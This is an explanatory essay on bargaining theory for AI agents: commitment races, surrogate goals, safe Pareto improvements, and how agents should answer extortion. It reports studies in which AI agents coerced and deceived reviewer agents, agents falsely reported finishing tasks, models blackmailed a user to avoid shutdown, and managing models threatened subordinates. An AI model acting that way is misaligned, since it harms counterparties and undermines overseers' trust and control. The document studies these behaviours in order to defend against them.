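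Suppose each driver must decide whether to commit before seeing what the other has done, and a driver who has not committed swerves. If the other driver commits with probability q, committing is worth 5(1 − q) − 9q on average, and waiting is worth 3(1 − q) + q. Committing is better if q is below one sixth. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits one time in six, so they crash one time in 36. If both underestimate the chance that the other will commit, they crash more often.

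Kokotajlo also describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are well-known rules for fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the gains proportional to the most each side could gain.

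Suppose A and B must share 100 hours of computing time. A can use all of it, B can use only 50 hours, and neither gets any without an agreement. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 67 and B 33. If A has committed to fight rather than accept fewer than 67 hours, and B has committed to fight rather than accept fewer than 50, they will fight, even though each is defending a reasonable idea of fairness.

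One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each benefits from committing before the others do. People seldom get into such fights, but he thinks AIs could get into them more easily, since they can commit by changing their code and may be able to prove they have done so. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

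In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent AIs could avoid these races. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. A waiting period before commitments become binding could also help, since it would let agents withdraw incompatible demands. But it might start another race, in which each side waits for the other to withdraw first.

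### Giving threateners a harmless target

A policy of refusal does not reduce the harm from threats that are carried out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes an agent respond to threats that would not hurt its principal if carried out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

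Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for his business. Alice, a competitor, threatens to spend $100 on hostile ads unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in, but if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

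Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $400 and the advertisements would cost him $1,000. His agent gives in to 70% of threats, and Alice carries out the rest. Each threat to advertise costs Bob an average of $580, with $280 from giving in and $300 from the advertisements. A threat to burn money costs him only the $280.

Alice gains as much as before, so she still has an incentive to threaten Bob. If the surrogate goal made threats easier and their number more than doubled, Bob would be worse off than without it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann therefore argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners would have a reason to punish agents for adopting such goals, and they would aim the punishment at something the principal really cares about. He sees the same risk in a firm commitment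 never to give in, though he thinks such commitments may still prove valuable.

This neutrality is hard to achieve when the threatener knows things that the target does not. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically. In the example, Alice's advertisements might win her $40 worth of customers from Bob. The campaign would then cost her a net $60, so she would rather threaten to advertise than to burn $100. Bob could tell his agent to take a threat to burn $60 just as seriously, but this would make threats cheaper for anyone who could not win his customers.

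A surrogate goal protects the principal only if the threatener believes the goal is real. If Alice thinks Bob's agent is pretending to care about burned money, she will threaten to advertise. Even if she believes the agent does care, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat of burning money when the agent responds equally to both threats. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertising, but if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, he would face more advertisements than before.

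Once the agent has the goal, it has an incentive to hide it, because anyone who learns of it can use it to make threats. Baumann thinks it would be easier to announce the change beforehand or to build the goal in from the start, and that advanced AIs might verify the goal by simulating one another. The agent might also want to remove the goal or protect it with another surrogate. He suggests preventing this with a commitment not to change its goals again.

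The goal should not affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. Baumann's example is the goal of preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across, which hardly ever occur by accident. The goal could also take effect only once someone makes a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from trade, as would an agent that refuses every threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

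A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) calls a change to a game "safe" if it leaves every party at least as well off however their representatives would have played the original game. Surrogate goals are a special case, since they make Bob better off if a threat is carried out and leave Alice as well off as before.

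Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the general idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. The commissions would normally back their decisions with soldiers, but the countries could agree that each will send only its leader instead.

| What the commissions decide | Payoffs with soldiers | Payoffs with leaders only |
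|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands it and the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both yield | 1 each | 1 each |

If the commissions knew that a clash between leaders was harmless, they would have less reason to yield. The countries therefore instruct them to treat it as if it had a payoff of −3, the same as a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should decide the same way, but no war follows when both demand the desert. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since a country with soldiers could invade a neighbour that had sent only its leader.

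If the commissions played the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time. War would break out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff would be 0.75. Replacing war with the harmless clash would raise that payoff to 1. The countries do not need to know these probabilities, because the change cannot make either worse off as long as their commissions play both games the same way.

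Such an agreement can still leave some bad outcomes possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version of Chicken in which the drivers play a symbolic game beforehand and bind themselves to act on the result. Driver B has a third option, conceding, which gives A 8 and B nothing. Normally B would never choose this, but A can promise to pay him 3 for conceding, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3.

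With such payments, the drivers can move every payoff halfway towards 5. The payoff for swerving while the other driver dares rises from 1 to 3, and the payoff when both swerve rises from 3 to 4. A crash, originally worth −9 to each driver, becomes a lottery worth −2. In that lottery, they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. The symbolic game has the same structure as the original, so the drivers should play it the same way. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such improvements possible substantially more often.

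These arrangements require agents that can make binding commitments, an ability that also makes commitment races possible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that work out what they would do by default and "renegotiate" if the result would be bad for both sides. If two agents with incompatible demands both used such programs, they could replace the fight with something less harmful. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AIs or their overseers might make commitments that rule this out.

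### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Bob's surrogate goal works as intended only if his agent responds to burned money exactly as it would have responded to hostile advertisements. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether they could make language models respond this way. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a place in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading the rumours.

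Researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a single prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, which trained an existing model further on examples so that it would answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.

In the three-step method, a program ran the model separately for each step. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version. It had no access to the earlier steps when it answered, so it could not treat the threat as less serious on the grounds that the harm was not real. The fourth method added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

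For each scenario, the researchers collected 20 answers to estimate how often a model gave in. They measured the match by averaging

(p₁ − p₀)²

over the scenarios, where p₀ is the original model's chance of giving in to the ordinary threat and p₁ is the modified model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat. A value of zero is a perfect match, and 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points.

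Chance alone can make the match look much worse than it is. If a model gave in to both threats half the time, the squared difference between its rates in two sets of 20 answers would still average 0.025. Correcting for this put some of the estimates slightly below zero.

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points, or more than 10 if the model did not write out its reasoning |
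| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps, with or without fine-tuned rewriting | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column shows the approximate average change in how often a model acted to stop money from burning in 1,216 other scenarios where nobody was making a threat. A model with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste resources on this, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes.

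Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not harm GPT-4's performance. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. The method worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

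The prompts partly shaped the models' ordinary responses. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made a perfect match trivial. Others often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers rewrote the prompts to get more varied answers to real threats and fewer concessions to pointless ones.

The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, trained in April 2024 on 69 of the scenarios and tested on the other 32. It was long out of date by 2026, so the experiment shows that a language model can be given a surrogate goal, but not how current models would behave.

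The experiment also tested only the target's side. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent could also answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment included no threatener who could choose between the two threats, so it could not show whether one would trust the surrogate goal enough to threaten to burn money instead. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future studies measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

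## How an AI agent should answer a threatening counterparty

A policy for AI agents has to suit the models they run on. In the surrogate-goal experiments, each model gave in or refused in a written scenario with no live counterparty. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent pressure another over several messages.

### How models respond to threats

The researchers built five test environments. In three, one agent asks a reviewing agent to approve a piece of software, a scientific report or a plan to use personal data. The reviewing agent checks the request against written rules, and every request contains a fault that should lead to rejection. In the fourth, two agents arrange a meeting for their users. The fifth, on joint research, tests only persuasion.

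The influencing agents ran on six models and had instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce. Coercion meant threatening and imposing penalties, and the agents could carry out their threats within the simulation. The targets ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Instruction | Change in reviewers' approval rate | Meetings at the influencer's preferred time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
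| Coerce | +5.7 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Persuade | +18.9 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | +31.2 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |

Coercion had no detectable effect on the reviews of personal data. The average effect was low partly because attackers refused to coerce, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 declining in 95% of its runs. Approvals rose by 15 points in runs where the agent did try, but selecting runs by the agent's behavior can bias the result. A method that avoids most of this bias gives an estimated effect of about 6 points per attempt.

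Even this modest gain may not come from the threats. Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98% of its runs and won approval in 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats and won approval equally often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.20 made threats in every run but won approval in only 13% and 12%. No reviewer cited a threat as a reason for approving. The reviewers may have been persuaded by arguments that came with the threats, or they may have given in to the threats and used the arguments as an excuse.

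When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. In 77% of these rejections, they said the threat did not affect their assessment.

Threats worked better in the scheduling task. Without special instructions, the influencing agents won their preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. But the coercing agents also ended many runs with no meeting. Smith and colleagues scored a preferred time as 1, an acceptable time as 0.5, and a costly time or no meeting as 0. On that scale, the coercing agents averaged about 0.54, hardly better than the 0.5 they would have got by always settling for an acceptable time. An agent that could have had an acceptable time gains from a threat only if the target gives in more than half the time.

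Most of the breakdowns involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise, which the coercing agent turned down. The coercing agent got nothing, but the target's user didn't get a meeting either. The 44.7% is an upper bound, because these talks were limited to eight messages instead of the usual twelve.

The results are encouraging but narrow. The reviewers had written rules and a plain reason to reject, while an agent that buys supplies often has neither. Agents told to use influence could keep trying after a rejection, but the comparison runs ended at the first decision, so the effects on approval include the benefit of extra chances. The models may also have detected the test. Most importantly for deterrence, each run was a separate encounter, so the experiment did not test whether refusing reduces later threats.

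### Telling threats from hard bargaining

An agent can follow a policy on threats only if it recognises them. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers* (Karbing, Torr and Hammond, 2026), which studies how models reason about threats and offers but not how well they use threats themselves.

An AI agent can start with the labelling rule in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026). The rule counts a message as a threat if the sender signals that it will worsen the other side's position unless the other side changes course, such as "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further." Aggressive language alone is not a threat, and a warning that talks may fail counts only if the sender uses it as leverage.

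This rule helps to spot pressure, but it is too broad to identify extortion because it also covers a supplier who presses for a higher price and really can sell the goods elsewhere. The agent also needs to ask whether the counterparty would have any reason to carry out the threat if it could not make a demand. The answer is usually clear for a threat to publish stolen records and often unclear for a threat to stop deliveries.

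False alarms matter because extortion makes up a small share of all demands. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 demands are extortion, and the agent flags all 10 along with 1% of the others. It would flag about 110 demands, about 100 of them ordinary. If it broke off talks each time, it would end about ten legitimate negotiations for every extorter it stopped. When the agent flags a demand, it should instead block unusual payments and bring in a human, while continuing normal business.

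### Limits on what the agent can give

The agent should have no authority to pay in response to a threat. The same limit should cover anything else the threatener might want, such as data, passwords or an approval. The payment system should enforce the limit on payments by accepting only approved payees and amounts, rather than relying on an instruction to the agent, because language models do not always follow instructions.

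Such a spending limit also gives the agent something true to tell the threatener. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Claude may negotiate for one person against another person's agent, and should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. An agent that follows this rule can report a real limit but cannot invent one. Kidnap insurers get a similar benefit when they make clients raise the ransom themselves.

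Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, except where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Payment under threat fits that description well, since blackmailers can exploit an agent that weighs each threat on its merits. Askell and colleagues also let Claude treat a clearly adversarial agent with suspicion, and tell it to treat instructions in outside material as information rather than commands.

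OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The agent must keep to these limits even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. Any other agents it uses must obey the same limits, so a threatener should not get a better answer from one of them. The model must not change how it interprets its higher-ranking rules because someone claims that thousands of people will die unless it complies.

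Both companies warn that their models may not always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec, but none of the main changes listed concerns threats. The published rules contain the elements of a policy on extortion, but the principal still has to combine and enforce them.

One objection to limiting the agent is that its human principal can still pay. If threateners expect the principal to pay whenever the agent passes on a demand, the limit won't deter them and will only stop the agent from paying by mistake or in haste. To deter threats, the principal also needs a policy of its own, preferably one chosen before any demand arrives.

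### Talking, checking and referring

The agent can still reply to the threatener by acknowledging the message, asking for evidence and explaining that someone else will decide. It should not make an offer, predict what the principal will do or discuss how much harm the threat would cause, because each of these helps the threatener set a price.

The agent should also limit how many messages it exchanges with the threatener. When Smith and colleagues tested persuasion in the joint research task, it was much weaker in short conversations than in longer ones. A threatener with unlimited messages can keep trying until some argument works. The agent could, for example, answer twice and leave further replies to a human.

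The agent should check whatever facts it safely can before it answers any claim. In the runs with instructions to deceive, reviewers approved 43% of requests when the influencing agent made a false claim and 27% when it did not. False claims also appeared in 42% of the coercion runs, so a model that resists a threat can still believe a false claim that comes with it. To check a claim, the agent should use contact details the principal already holds, not links or phone numbers from the threatening message. It should not share the result with the threatener, because confirming that stolen records are genuine tells him that he has something valuable.

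Threats may affect a model's judgement even when it does not give in. Samancioglu (2025) compared 3,390 answers from three models under six kinds of threat and found systematic changes in how certain the answers were. Some measures of performance improved by as much as 1,336%, probably from a tiny starting value. This is weak evidence about agents running on newer models, but it is a reason to let a separate model or a person assess the case from a plain summary. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the steps of their surrogate-goal method partly because the style of the surrounding text can influence a model's answer.

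The agent should then refer the matter to its principal through a channel that the threatener cannot read or imitate. It should report the demand, the deadline, the evidence and everything it has said to the threatener. If nobody answers before the deadline, the agent still should not pay, because threateners would then time their demands for when the principal is unlikely to answer.

A record of all this helps the principal, the police and an insurer, but it should not rely on the agent's account alone. Logs from the email and payment systems are more reliable than an agent's description of its own conduct. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in realistic settings, found several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. Smith and colleagues asked their influencing agents whether they had said anything they believed to be false. When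 a model had made false claims, it acknowledged doing so in anywhere from 18% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview).

The agent should also not reveal the principal's insurance coverage or reservation price, the most the principal would pay. Suppose an extorter believes that 80% of firms like the victim would pay up to $20,000 and the rest up to $80,000. He will demand $20,000, which all of them would pay, because demanding $80,000 would bring him only $16,000 on average. If the agent reveals that an insurer would cover $80,000, the extorter will demand that instead.

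An agent without this information cannot reveal it, so the principal should store it elsewhere. Telling the agent to keep it secret is riskier, since a skilled counterparty can infer a lot from how the agent replies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* makes the related point that theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and feel, helps agents cooperate but can also help them manipulate.

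### Many copies of one agent

A company may supply the same agent to thousands of customers. If every copy refuses to pay, someone who threatens one of them learns what to expect from the rest. The agent therefore builds a reputation for refusing much faster than a single victim could, and new customers share that reputation from their first day.

The supplier can also solve the prisoner's dilemma among the 1,000 firms that looked alike to attackers, because if it chooses one policy for all of them, it has good reason to choose refusal. Its customers would still be tempted to switch the limit off, so the supplier should make that hard to do during an attack.

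A weakness shared by copies of an agent, however, is worth far more to an attacker than a weakness in one victim. Suppose a threat costs $1 to send and each copy could pay $2,000. The attacker breaks even if one copy in 2,000 pays. If he threatens 10,000 copies and 1% of them pay, he spends $10,000 and collects $200,000. He can also buy a copy of the agent and practise on it in private until he finds a message that works.

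By this calculation, a model that refuses 99% of threats is still a very profitable target. The supplier would also find it hard to prove that the model does much better. If n independent tests produce no payment, the true payment rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate of one in 2,000, the supplier would need about 6,000 tests without a payment. Even then, the tests would cover only the kinds of message the testers had thought of.

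Results from one setting may not apply to another. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, the effect of each kind of influence varied a lot with the task and the pair of models. This variation is the strongest reason to put the limit in the payment system, where it protects every copy of the agent regardless of what the model decides.

### When AI does the extorting

Extorters can use AI agents too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the previous year in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a managing model would coerce a subordinate model that refused a task. The models from every developer in the study except Anthropic threatened the subordinate.

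Another summary of the same work, *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, adds that the other developers' models coerced much more when the prompt described the agents as manager and subordinate rather than peers. The manager framing also made the models more likely to suspect a test, so their behaviour in real use could differ. An agent's policy on threats should still cover messages from other agents in the same organisation.

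A criminal needs only a model that will threaten people when told to. The larger danger is that such a model could do work he would otherwise pay people to do, such as sorting stolen files, writing to victims and bargaining with them. If AI cut the cost of an attack from $10,000 to $1,000, a criminal demanding a $100,000 ransom would break even if 1% of victims paid, rather than 10%.

| Cost of an attack | Break-even chance of payment for a $100,000 ransom | Smallest ransom worth seeking if 20% of victims pay |
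|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| $1,000 | 1% | $5,000 |
| $100 | 0.1% | $500 |

The costs in the table are assumptions, and attackers who use AI still have to pay to launder the money. But if costs fall this far, refusal alone is unlikely to make extortion unprofitable, since far more than 1% of ransomware victims still pay. Judging by the last column, extorters would also turn to small firms and individuals, who were previously not worth the effort.

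A higher risk of punishment could offset the lower cost of attacks. If being caught is as bad for the attacker as losing $100,000, raising the chance of capture by nine percentage points adds $9,000 to the expected cost of each attack. That would bring the break-even chance of payment back up from 1% to 10%. Policing would have to improve a lot to do this, especially against someone who can launch thousands of attacks from abroad. Protecting data better may be easier, because it can raise the attacker's costs before he has anything to threaten with.

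Cheap automation also makes slow bargaining less effective. Stalling works for kidnap insurers partly because guarding a hostage is expensive, but a stolen file costs almost nothing to keep, and an automated negotiator can wait for months. Delay still gives the victim time to restore systems and warn customers, but it puts little pressure on the extorter to accept less.

### A purchasing agent and stolen customer data

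Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to buy packaging. The agent can spend up to $5,000 per order with approved suppliers. One evening it receives a message that appears to come from a supplier's agent. The sender claims to hold the records of 12,000 customers and threatens to publish them unless the shop pays $40,000 into a new account by midnight.

The sender would have no reason to publish the records if it could not demand money, so this is extortion. The agent cannot pay, because the account is not on the approved list and the sum is above its limit. It proceeds as follows:

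1. It alerts the manager on call and the person responsible for security, and saves the message without opening any attachments.
2. It replies that it has no authority to make the payment and has passed the demand on.
3. It asks for the records belonging to 20 customer numbers that the shop has chosen at random, the kind of test Klue suggested to its customers.
4. It contacts the real supplier through the details already on file, to find out whether the message is genuine.
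5. It passes any sample to the security team without telling the sender whether the records are real.

Suppose the records are genuine. The manager expects total losses of $300,000 if they appear online, but $200,000 of that will come from the theft itself, since the shop has to warn its customers either way. Publication would therefore add $100,000. The shop can't verify a promise to delete the records, but the manager guesses that paying would reduce the chance of publication from 60% to 30%. That reduction is worth $30,000, less than the demand, so the shop should refuse even if it ignores the effect on later attacks.

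If the demand were $20,000, paying would save the shop $10,000 on this occasion. But if the manager thinks paying would add more than $10,000 to the shop's expected losses from later extortion, refusing is still better. That increase is hard to estimate, and the agent has no special ability to do so.

The case would be different if the supplier had said it would stop deliveries until the shop paid an overdue invoice of $4,000. A supplier has an ordinary reason not to deliver to a customer who does not pay, so the agent should check the invoice and pay it if it is correct. If the supplier also threatened to publish customer data, the shop would still owe the $4,000 and could pay it in the usual way while refusing anything extra.

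### When refusing could cost lives

Suppose an extorter has locked the system a hospital uses to calculate drug doses, and patients may die before staff can restore it. Reviewers in the experiments by Smith and colleagues often disregarded threats even when rejecting the request put a named person at risk. Disregarding a threat is defensible when the question is whether software is safe to release, but a hospital deciding whether to pay should consider the danger to patients.

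The hospital's agent should still be unable to pay. It cannot reliably tell a real danger from an invented one, and an emergency exception would encourage extorters to claim that lives were at stake. A human has to decide, because the choice involves a tradeoff between the safety of current and future patients, and someone must be accountable for it.

In this case, the agent should raise the alarm immediately, before checking the extorter's claims. While a human investigates, it can hand dose calculations back to the pharmacists and keep the extorter talking. The hospital needs to name in advance a person with authority to decide, and a deputy in case that person does not answer. If neither answers, the agent should call other managers and the emergency services.

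Suppose each hour without the system carries a 0.5% chance of a patient's death. Staff need 48 hours to restore it from backups, or 24 hours with the extorter's key. Paying would reduce expected deaths from 0.24 to 0.12. If it led to one more similar attack, on a hospital that also paid, the 0.12 expected deaths there would cancel the gain. An official who thinks the payment would cause, on average, far fewer than one extra attack could reasonably pay, provided the law allows it and the extorter has shown that the key works.

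Requiring a human decision could occasionally lead to a death that an immediate payment would have prevented. In this example, an hour's delay adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk, so the hospital should practise reaching the right person within minutes. It should also practise calculating doses without the system. If staff could halve the hourly risk that way, paying would save only half as many lives, and the extorter would have less leverage.
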